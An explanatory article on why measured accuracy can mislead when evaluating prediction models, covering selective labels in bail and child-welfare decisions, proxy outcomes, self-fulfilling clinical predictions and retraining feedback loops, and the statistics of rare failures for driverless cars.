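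Suppose a strict judge made the 600 releases above. A lenient colleague with a similar group of 1,000 defendants releases 900, and 150 of them fail to appear. The algorithm then detains the 300 of those 900 with the highest scores. If 40 of the remaining 600 failed to appear, the algorithm has beaten the strict judge, who had 60 failures at the same release rate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes the two studies as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges. In this example, though, the strict judge was beaten by a combined rule that detains everyone the lenient judge detained, plus the people the algorithm chose. The comparison doesn't show how the algorithm would handle the 100 people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

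The lenient judge's cases also tighten the bounds. Only 100 of their outcomes are missing, so the failure rate if everyone were released must be between 15% and 25%. Because the caseloads are alike, the same range applies to the strict judge's defendants. Apart from chance variation, this rules out the 14% obtained by weighting and suggests that the strict judge was acting on something not in the record.

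Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Assignment qualifies if judges differ in leniency, if it is unrelated to how risky the defendants are, and if the choice of judge affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. With one more condition, it is possible to calculate an exact failure rate by dividing the difference in failures by the difference in releases:

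failure rate = (150 − 60) / (900 − 600) = 30%

This answer can't be right, because the rate is at most 25%. The extra condition is that how much the judges differ over a person must be unrelated to that person's risk, among defendants with the same record. In the example, the judges differ most over risky defendants, so the ratio mainly reflects the extra people whom the lenient judge released. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong, and derive bounds for when those conditions fail.

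### Relying on experts who agree

Comparing decision-makers doesn't help with cases that all of them would refuse. For these, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' shared judgement as the true label. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is on record for every case. They use the expert label if the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, and weight the remaining cases as in the bail example.

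Researchers tried this approach on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data cover 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, but show whether a child went into care within 730 days only for referrals that workers chose to investigate.

The added labels did not change overall performance, probably because workers were almost certain to screen out only a few calls. The researchers also built a partly artificial version of the data, in which workers were always right about the cases they confidently screened out. On this data, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the others, and testing it only on investigated cases did not reveal the problem.

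The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. If call workers share a prejudice about certain families, the labels will reflect that prejudice, and a model can score well by repeating it. De-Arteaga and colleagues left that problem to future work. The method also can't fill in labels for borderline cases where experts disagree.

### Comparing two options without knowing every outcome

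Choosing between two ways of making decisions requires knowing which is better, and that can be easier to establish than the error rate of either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This risk score uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict failure to appear, new crime and new violent crime. It also contributes to a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The missing outcome is what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

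Randomisation gives both groups about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose judges give signature bonds to 500 such people per 1,000 cases when they see the score, and to 480 when they don't. Judges who see the score must then impose needless cash bail on about 20 fewer people per 1,000 cases, even though nobody knows how many such cases either group had. The reasoning fails if defendants behave differently on learning that the judge saw a score, or if judges apply lessons from one case to the next.

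In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, showing judges the recommendation did not significantly improve their decisions. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to judges. No group in the trial always followed the recommendation, so the second finding relies on bounds. The bounds were narrow enough to be useful because, without the score, judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond in only 9.4% of cases.

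An evaluator can sometimes even show that one algorithm is better than another whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, do this by assuming that the algorithm already in use is right in every case where the outcome is missing. Suppose that algorithm makes 90 errors on the 600 released defendants, while a rival makes 50. If the two disagree about 25 of the 400 detained defendants, whose outcomes are missing, the assumption gives the rival 25 more errors, for a total of 75, which is still fewer than 90. Any other assumption about the 400 leaves the rival at least as far ahead.

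Liu and colleagues require the rival algorithm to make fewer errors in each of two groups, such as two racial groups, without widening the gap in how often the groups receive a given decision. If such a rival exists, a regulator could ask an organisation why it has not replaced its algorithm. The method requires no assumptions about how judges chose whom to release, but it needs some recorded outcomes, both good and bad, for every type of defendant. As of October 2026, applications to real data were still in preparation.

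### When the recorded outcome is a substitute

Even a complete set of recorded outcomes is not much help if they are proxy labels, which stand in for something nobody measured. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on AI-assisted decisions has largely overlooked the difference between proxies and the outcomes they stand in for, even though models trained on proxies have contributed to the unwarranted firing of teachers and perpetuated unequal access to medical resources.

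| What matters | What the data record | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Crime after release | Re-arrest | Police miss many crimes and patrol some areas more than others |
| Child maltreatment | Placement in care | Agencies miss some cases, and children enter care for other reasons too |
| Disease | Billing codes | Clinicians miss some cases, and hospitals code inconsistently |
| Medical need | Cost of care | People who struggle to get care cost less when equally ill |

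A model can predict a proxy outcome well and still be useless for predicting the real one. In a deliberately extreme example, 400 of 2,000 people live in a heavily policed district. A quarter of the people in each area commit a new crime, which makes 100 offenders in the district and 400 elsewhere. Police arrest 80 of the 100, but only 20 of the 400. A model that flags everyone in the district flags 80% of the people who are re-arrested and 17% of the rest, for an AUC of 0.82. Measured against actual crime, it flags 20% of offenders and 20% of everyone else, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. A held-out test set would not expose this, because its labels are also arrests.

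Adding inputs can therefore do harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common assumption among developers that an uninformative input is harmless because the algorithm will ignore it. In the example, a person's district strongly predicts arrests but not crime. Adding it to a model would raise the test score, but it would also give defendants from the heavily policed district higher risk scores for no good reason.

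A proxy outcome can move in the opposite direction from the outcome it stands in for. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their medical costs while improving their health. Billing codes, which Epic used to identify cases for its first sepsis model, miss illnesses that nobody recognised, so a model that correctly flags one is scored as raising a false alarm.

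Both problems occur in child welfare. The Allegheny data lack outcomes for calls that workers screened out, and for the rest they record placement rather than maltreatment. Call workers also consider a wider range of harms than placement, so a worker who disagrees with the model may be judging something the model wasn't trained to predict. Bounds on the missing outcomes can give a range for how many screened-out children would have gone into care, but not for how many were being mistreated.

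More data of the same kind cannot settle whether a proxy is misleading. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the label with other health outcomes, examining some records more closely, or running a dedicated study. The consensus statement *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset publishers explain who chose the labels and how, and identify any proxies. A hospital could also have doctors review a random sample of charts, including those of patients without the billing code, to estimate how much disease the code misses. Courts cannot make a similar check for crimes that the police never discovered, because they have no records of them.

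## Predictions that change the outcomes used to check them

Even a complete record of the right outcome can mislead if people have acted on the model's predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the repayments become harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. The prediction is self-fulfilling, because acting on it helped to make it true. The paper also describes a self-defeating prediction, which becomes false because people act on it. A model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital after discharge, so staff arrange extra follow-up and the patient stays well.

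Both effects are absent from a test set collected before anyone used the model, but they appear in the data evaluators later use to check whether the model still works.

### A harmful rule with a better score

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment among people with end-stage cancer. Palliative radiotherapy has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones don't respond at all, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment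 from the only patients it was helping.

To illustrate the effect on the AUC, suppose that half of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: survived / died | Fast-growing: survived / died | Overall survival | AUC |
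|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 350 / 150 | 200 / 300 | 55% | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 350 / 150 | 100 / 400 | 45% | 0.75 |

In the preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show that when a model uses a single yes-or-no feature, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of those who died who had fast-growing ones:

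AUC before = (350/550 + 300/450) / 2 ≈ 0.65

AUC after = (350/450 + 400/550) / 2 ≈ 0.75

The model gives every patient the same prediction as before. Its AUC rises because 100 more people die, all from the group it already predicted would do badly. Someone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

### When a rise in AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it to decide on treatment. They call it harmful to a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They work out when a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful.

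The setting is deliberately simple. The treatment and outcome are binary, and the model uses one binary feature, which divides patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat a patient only if the predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which lies between the two groups' predicted probabilities. The mix of patients stays the same, and the outcome is never certain in either group.

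Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. If treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, as an effective treatment does when the outcome is survival, the AUC rises. If doctors used to treat everyone, the rule takes treatment away from the group with the lower predicted probability, and that group's outcome rate falls further. If they used to treat no one, the rule gives treatment to the group with the higher predicted probability, and that group's rate rises. Both changes widen the gap between the groups' rates. If treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the same changes in treatment move the rates in the opposite direction, and the AUC falls.

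A model with an excellent AUC on past data, including data from other hospitals, can become a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy as easily as a model with a poor AUC.

The rule harms a group only if it withdraws a treatment that was helping that group or introduces one that hurts it. Because the other group's treatment stays the same, harm to one group also worsens the average outcome. In this setting, one can therefore tell whether a model did harm by knowing whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, what doctors did before, and which way the AUC moved.

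| Predicted outcome | Who gets treatment under the rule | Policy before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
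| Bad, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the top row. In the third row, which is less intuitive, the rule stops treating low-risk patients. A rise in AUC then means that these patients had fewer heart attacks without the treatment, so the treatment had been harming them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for many combinations of treatment effect and patient risk to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under extreme conditions. They found such models even when the treatment helped patients on average and its effect was moderate and similar in the two groups. In some of these cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

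### An alert that looks worse because it worked

The bottom row of the table describes many hospital alerts, which lead staff to treat high-risk patients who would otherwise have gone untreated. If the treatment works, the AUC falls. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts which ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When it flags a patient, clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never drops.

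Suppose the model puts 200 of 1,000 patients at high risk. Without an alert, blood pressure drops in 50% of them and in 10% of the other 800. With an alert, prompt treatment cuts the rate in the high-risk group to 15%.

| | Drops among 200 high-risk patients | Drops among 800 others | Total | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 100 | 80 | 180 | 50% | 0.72 |
| Alert in use | 30 | 80 | 110 | 15% | 0.54 |

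The alert has spared 70 patients, yet most of its warnings now look like false alarms. If treatment had cut the rate among high-risk patients to 10%, the same as everyone else's, the AUC would be exactly 0.5. A hospital that withdrew every model with an AUC below 0.6 would switch off this alert and keep the harmful radiotherapy rule.

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy, and clinicians may then stop trusting them. The researchers suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow the models' recommendations. If clinicians usually act on an alert and the treatment is known to work, a drop in accuracy may be a sign of success. If they ignore the alerts, the drop must have another cause.

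A low AUC in a hospital that already uses a model may mean that the model predicts poorly, or that staff acted on its predictions and prevented the outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the second possibility for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, although differences in definition and timing explain its poor results more directly.

### Why good calibration can mean that nothing changed

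A calibration check would have shown the change in both examples. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived once the hospital stopped treating them. The alert predicted that 50% of high-risk patients would have a drop in blood pressure, but only 15% did.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that was calibrated on past data and that leads doctors to treat only one of two patient groups. They prove that it stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment policy is the same as before or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Calibration before deployment means that each group's prediction equals its old outcome rate, and calibration afterwards means that the same prediction also equals the new rate. The two rates must then be equal, so the model has not changed the outcome rate in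 either group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

Calling the model "useless" goes too far, because that judgment is based only on the predicted outcome. Suppose the hospital had predicted death instead of survival and given radiotherapy only to the patients at highest risk, those with fast-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 40%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. This would have met the hospital's original aim of reducing overtreatment.

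The proof also relies on there being only two groups. With a richer model, patients of different kinds can share a score. If doctors withdraw treatment from all patients with a score of 40%, half of those patients may do better and the other half equally worse. The model then still looks calibrated, although the change has affected many people. Even with a richer model, the average outcome cannot have changed if the mix of scores stays the same and the model is calibrated both before and after the change.

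Poor calibration after deployment is also hard to interpret. In the two examples, the gap between prediction and outcome shows whether patients were better or worse off, but only because nothing else changed. In a real hospital, the gap may also arise because the patients are different or because the model was badly calibrated from the start.

### How far the argument reaches

The most restrictive assumption is that doctors used to treat everyone or no one. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a hospital with a model that predicts recovery after knee replacement. The hospital intends to offer intensive rehabilitation to the patients who would benefit most, but because of cost it favours those likely to recover well. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly, which makes the model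 seem accurate.

Here the treatment of both groups may change, so the table no longer applies. Suppose the groups are the same size and half of each used to get intensive rehabilitation. Now everyone in the group with good prospects gets it and nobody in the other group does. If rehabilitation helps both groups, the AUC rises and the patients with poor prospects are worse off, but the overall recovery rate can go up or down. It goes up by 2.5 points if rehabilitation adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a good recovery in the group with good prospects and 20 points in the other, and down by 2.5 points if those effects are the other way round. The rise in AUC therefore does not show whether overall recovery improved.

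The other assumptions can fail too. Most models use many features and produce a range of scores, and doctors don't always follow a threshold. The mix of patients can also change after deployment, which can change the AUC even if the model has no effect on outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complex features and other treatment policies to future work. They recommend using the table only to look for possible harm after a hospital has put a model into use without a proper evaluation, not to evaluate new models.

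They used no patient data, so their result shows that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible, not how common they are. But the conditions for them are realistic. Doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, for example when ventilators run short in a pandemic. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to prevent futile treatment of patients expected to do badly.

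Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, told the Science Media Centre that the problem is less acute for diagnosis. When an AI system checks a scan for a tumour, later treatment cannot change whether the tumour was there at the time of the scan. Simpson also said in 2025 that the UK's National Health Service was not yet using outcome-predicting AI models very widely.

### Retraining on data the model has shaped

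Developers often retrain a model on recent data when its performance falls. If doctors have been acting on the model's predictions, those data reflect its influence, and retraining can build that influence into the next version.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their example, a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but nobody finds out because none of them receive it.

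*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and argues that both get in the way of learning. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, the record shows a correct prediction whether or not the patient would have died anyway.

A retrained model can also become very accurate about a situation that it has made worse. Researchers who study performative prediction, in which predictions influence the data used to judge them, measure a model by its performative risk:

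PR(*θ*) = the average error of model *θ* on the data that arise when people use model *θ*

In the radiotherapy example, a model retrained after the change would predict 70% and 20% survival. Its performative risk, measured as squared error, is 0.185. Under the old policy of treating everyone, the best possible predictions were 70% and 40%, with an error of 0.225. A developer who cared only about performative risk would therefore prefer the new policy, even though more people die under it.

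Retraining a self-defeating model causes a different problem. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare it to influenza vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, which reduces infections. A new estimate based on the lower figures then suggests that vaccination is no longer necessary.

They show that repeated retraining can end in either of two ways. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Suppose that doctors treat in proportion to the score, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the true risk by two-thirds of a point:

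next score = 50% − ⅔ × current score

If the first version of the model predicts a 50% risk, later versions predict about 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, and eventually settle at 30%. That prediction is accurate because a score of 30% prompts just enough treatment to lower the risk to 30%, but the patient gets only half the possible benefit.

If doctors respond more sharply, the scores may never settle. Suppose they treat fully when the predicted risk is above 30% and not at all when it is below. The first version predicts a 50% risk for a group of patients, doctors treat them, and the observed risk is 10%. The next version predicts 10%, similar patients go untreated, and the risk returns to 50%. Every second version leaves these high-risk patients untreated. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model does not guarantee better results in use, so an organisation may reject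 an update that is a real improvement.

Using one model can also make data less reliable for another. A team from Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan simulated the use of prediction models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. When the hospital had already been using a model for acute kidney injury, a new model for death lost 8% to 15%. When both models started at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These figures depend on how the researchers simulated changes in care, so they are not forecasts for a real hospital. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the lead researcher, Akhil Vaid, urges hospitals to track which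 patients' care predictions have influenced. Without that information, developers cannot tell which records are safe to use for training.

Scotland faced this problem when updating SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners (GPs) have had access to version 3 since 2012. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4, developed from the records of about 5.8 million residents. If GPs had given extra care to people with high version 3 scores, some of those people would have avoided admission, and their risk factors would look less dangerous in the new training data. Replacing version 3 with version 4 could then divert care from the people who had benefited from it.

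The same effect complicates the comparison between the two versions. Where their scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, version 4 was better calibrated. But if GPs prevented admissions because version 3 had predicted them, version 3 would appear to overestimate the risk even if it had been right. Since the score was available throughout Scotland, the researchers could not observe what would have happened without it. They propose giving GPs whichever of the two scores is higher. This protects people whose risk version 4 underestimates, but it slightly worsens AUC and calibration and prevents version 4 from correcting version 3 scores that are too high.

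### Keeping some patients outside the loop

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose the more direct solution of withholding scores from a random group of patients and retraining the model only on them. Their main example is ASPRE, a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Women with high scores can take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If developers retrained the model on these women, it would underestimate the risk of others like them. Women in the group without scores would get the best care available without ASPRE, and their outcomes would show the risk the score is meant to predict.

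Retraining only on patients who received a score but no treatment would bring back the problem of selective labels, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated.

Doctors will be less accurate in deciding which of the women without scores should take aspirin. If this group is too large, many women lose the benefit of the score, and if it is too small, the next version will be inaccurate for everybody. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen group size, the total harm can be limited to growing in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total harm would be about four times as great, so the harm per patient would halve. They argue that leaving some people out can be more ethical than the alternatives, which expose the whole population to inaccurate scores. This argument depends on risks changing enough over time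 to make updates necessary, and on more accurate scores leading to better outcomes.

Another option is to predict each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict 70% survival either way for patients with slow-growing tumours, but 40% with treatment and 20% without it for those with fast-growing tumours. The hospital could then see who benefits. Balcarcel and colleagues note that these models ideally need data from randomised trials. Developers can also use ordinary records, but only if the records include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

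## How much data rare failures require

A validation study can be too small to catch an important failure, even if it has complete records of the right outcome from before anyone acted on the model's predictions. If a system makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test on 2,000 cases has an 82% chance of containing no fatal mistakes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets through *n* independent test cases without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

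(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

When a test finds no dangerous errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate at 3 divided by the number of cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 10,000 cases without a dangerous error, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the test cannot rule out 300 such errors in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but a system that makes 300 errors per million uses still has a 5% chance of passing the test.

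The usual margin of error doesn't help when a system makes no errors in a test. It depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the observed error rate, so it is zero whether the test had ten cases or ten million.

A large test is still useful after one failure. The failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*n*.

The choice of which cases to count in *n* also matters. Suppose an AI system that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist misses no cancers in 10,000 images. If 1% of the images show cancer, the system had only 100 chances to miss one, so it could still be missing up to 3% of cancers. That is the same 300 errors per million X-rays as before, but for someone who has cancer, the chance of a miss could be as high as 3%.

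### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths and nearly 3 trillion miles driven.

They began with the best case, in which the cars kill nobody. Treating each mile as an independent case, they calculated the distance that would show, with 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than the human one:

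*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles.

Driverless cars can be safe enough and still fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. To have an 80% chance of passing, driverless cars would have to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers. Tests for rare failures tend to have low statistical power, which is the chance that a test detects a real difference.

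Since even very good cars will eventually have fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The margin of error on a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96 × √*x*, or 1.96 / √*x* as a share of the count. Setting this share to 0.2 gives *x* = (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet.

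Showing that the cars are safer than people takes longer still if the improvement is modest. With *H* as the human death rate and *λ* as the cars' rate, the distance is

*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*)]²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power. The test requires 11 billion miles if the cars are 20% safer and 215 billion if they are 5% safer. If the cars halved the death rate, the formula would give 1.1 billion miles, but it is unreliable for so few deaths. An exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion.

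Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they require far fewer miles:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
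| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and this has held up as a forecast. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to its parent company's chief executive in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news report. But Waymo was already carrying paying passengers for most of that distance.

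Waymo's 300 million miles do not settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, even though the total exceeds 275 million. That threshold applies only if the miles are free of deaths and the cars stay the same throughout, and Waymo has kept changing its software. Quartz (2026) also notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, while the human benchmark covers every road in the country. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, so reaching 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 more years unless the fleet grows.

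Waymo's crash record is more useful for studying outcomes that occur more often. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers crashes with any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury, because 56.7 million miles of driving was enough for statistical tests on these outcomes. Other companies have much less data. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that Tesla has not made clear whether its total includes supervised driving. Even if all 10 million miles were driverless and free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

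In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and assuming a small fleet does make the number of years look more dramatic. But putting 100,000 cars on the road amounts to releasing them, so the objection doesn't weaken the conclusion about testing before release.

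### Counting what engineers knew before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only how far a car has driven and how many people it has killed. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher whose reply Jones quotes, agrees that anyone with only that evidence would have to wait a long time. But nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, and Strigini thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

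*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that gives a probability to every possible death rate, and updates it with the data. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a new car. When the data contain few or no deaths, details of the prior that somebody chose for mathematical convenience can decide the result.

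Zhao and colleagues instead ask the assessor for only two statements. One is the probability *θ*, before road testing, that the car meets an engineering goal of a death rate of *ε* or lower. The other is a lower bound on the death rate, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses whichever leaves the assessor least confident after seeing the data.

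If nobody has died, this worst-case prior allows only two possibilities. Either the car exactly meets the goal, with probability *θ*, or its death rate is just above the highest acceptable rate, *p*. Each mile without a death then slightly favours the safer car:

odds that the car is acceptable = *θ* / (1 − *θ*) × e^(*n*(*p* − *ε*))

In the main example, the acceptable rate is that of human drivers, and the goal is 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means multiplying the odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving without a death. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

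| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated the results for 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the other two. An assessor who starts out undecided needs almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock found, while one who starts at 95% needs no road test. The method therefore shifts much of the burden of proof from road testing to justifying the prior. An assessor who starts at 90% must be confident to that degree, before the car has driven on a public road, that it will cause no more than one death in about 9 billion miles.

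Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a separate safety system, for example one that stops the car when something goes wrong. If that system is simple and does not use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Simulations and the track record of similar systems can also contribute. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add independent tests and formal procedures for turning expert judgement into probabilities. They accept that this evidence may not establish a single correct value of *θ*, and recommend checking whether the conclusion holds for other defensible values. In the example above, the conclusion depends heavily on *θ*, because changing it from 90% to 50% changes the required distance by about 200 million miles.

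A death during testing also greatly increases the number of miles required. The example sets the floor at one death in 10^15 miles, so under the worst-case prior, a car that meets the goal can be practically incapable of killing anyone. A single death is then strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the assessor who started at 90% confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles in total with one death to reach 95%, instead of 69 million with none. By Kalra and Paddock's method, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If the assessor had set the floor at one death in 10^12 miles, the total by Zhao and colleagues' formula would be about 920 million miles, although no test fleet could drive enough miles to distinguish the two floors.

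Salako and Muhammad found a case in which a single failure permanently destroys an assessor's confidence in a system. They consider a monitor inside a car that decides whether to intervene, and can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor sets a floor for the total error rate but not for each kind of error. Under the worst-case prior, one kind of error can then be impossible for a good monitor. If the monitor makes even one error of that kind, the assessor's confidence drops to zero, and no amount of faultless driving afterwards can restore it. Setting a separate floor for each kind of error avoids this. But if the car's logs don't record which kind of error occurred, the problem stays hidden and the calculated confidence can be dangerously optimistic.

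Zhao and colleagues' basic model also assumes that the chance of a death is the same in every mile and that miles are independent. Developers keep updating their cars and sending them to new cities, so the researchers extended the method to cover such changes. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The 80% case requires more miles than the first version did because the assessor had 90% confidence that the first version met the goal, but is only 80% certain that the second is no worse.

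Zhao and colleagues advise against using the trend in disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over, to decide whether a car is safe. Developers might hope to learn about safety sooner from disengagements than from rare failures, because disengagements happen much more often. But as a car improves, its safety driver may pay less attention or trust it too much, so takeovers can become rarer without a matching improvement in safety. A long downward trend also can't show that the latest update made the car better.

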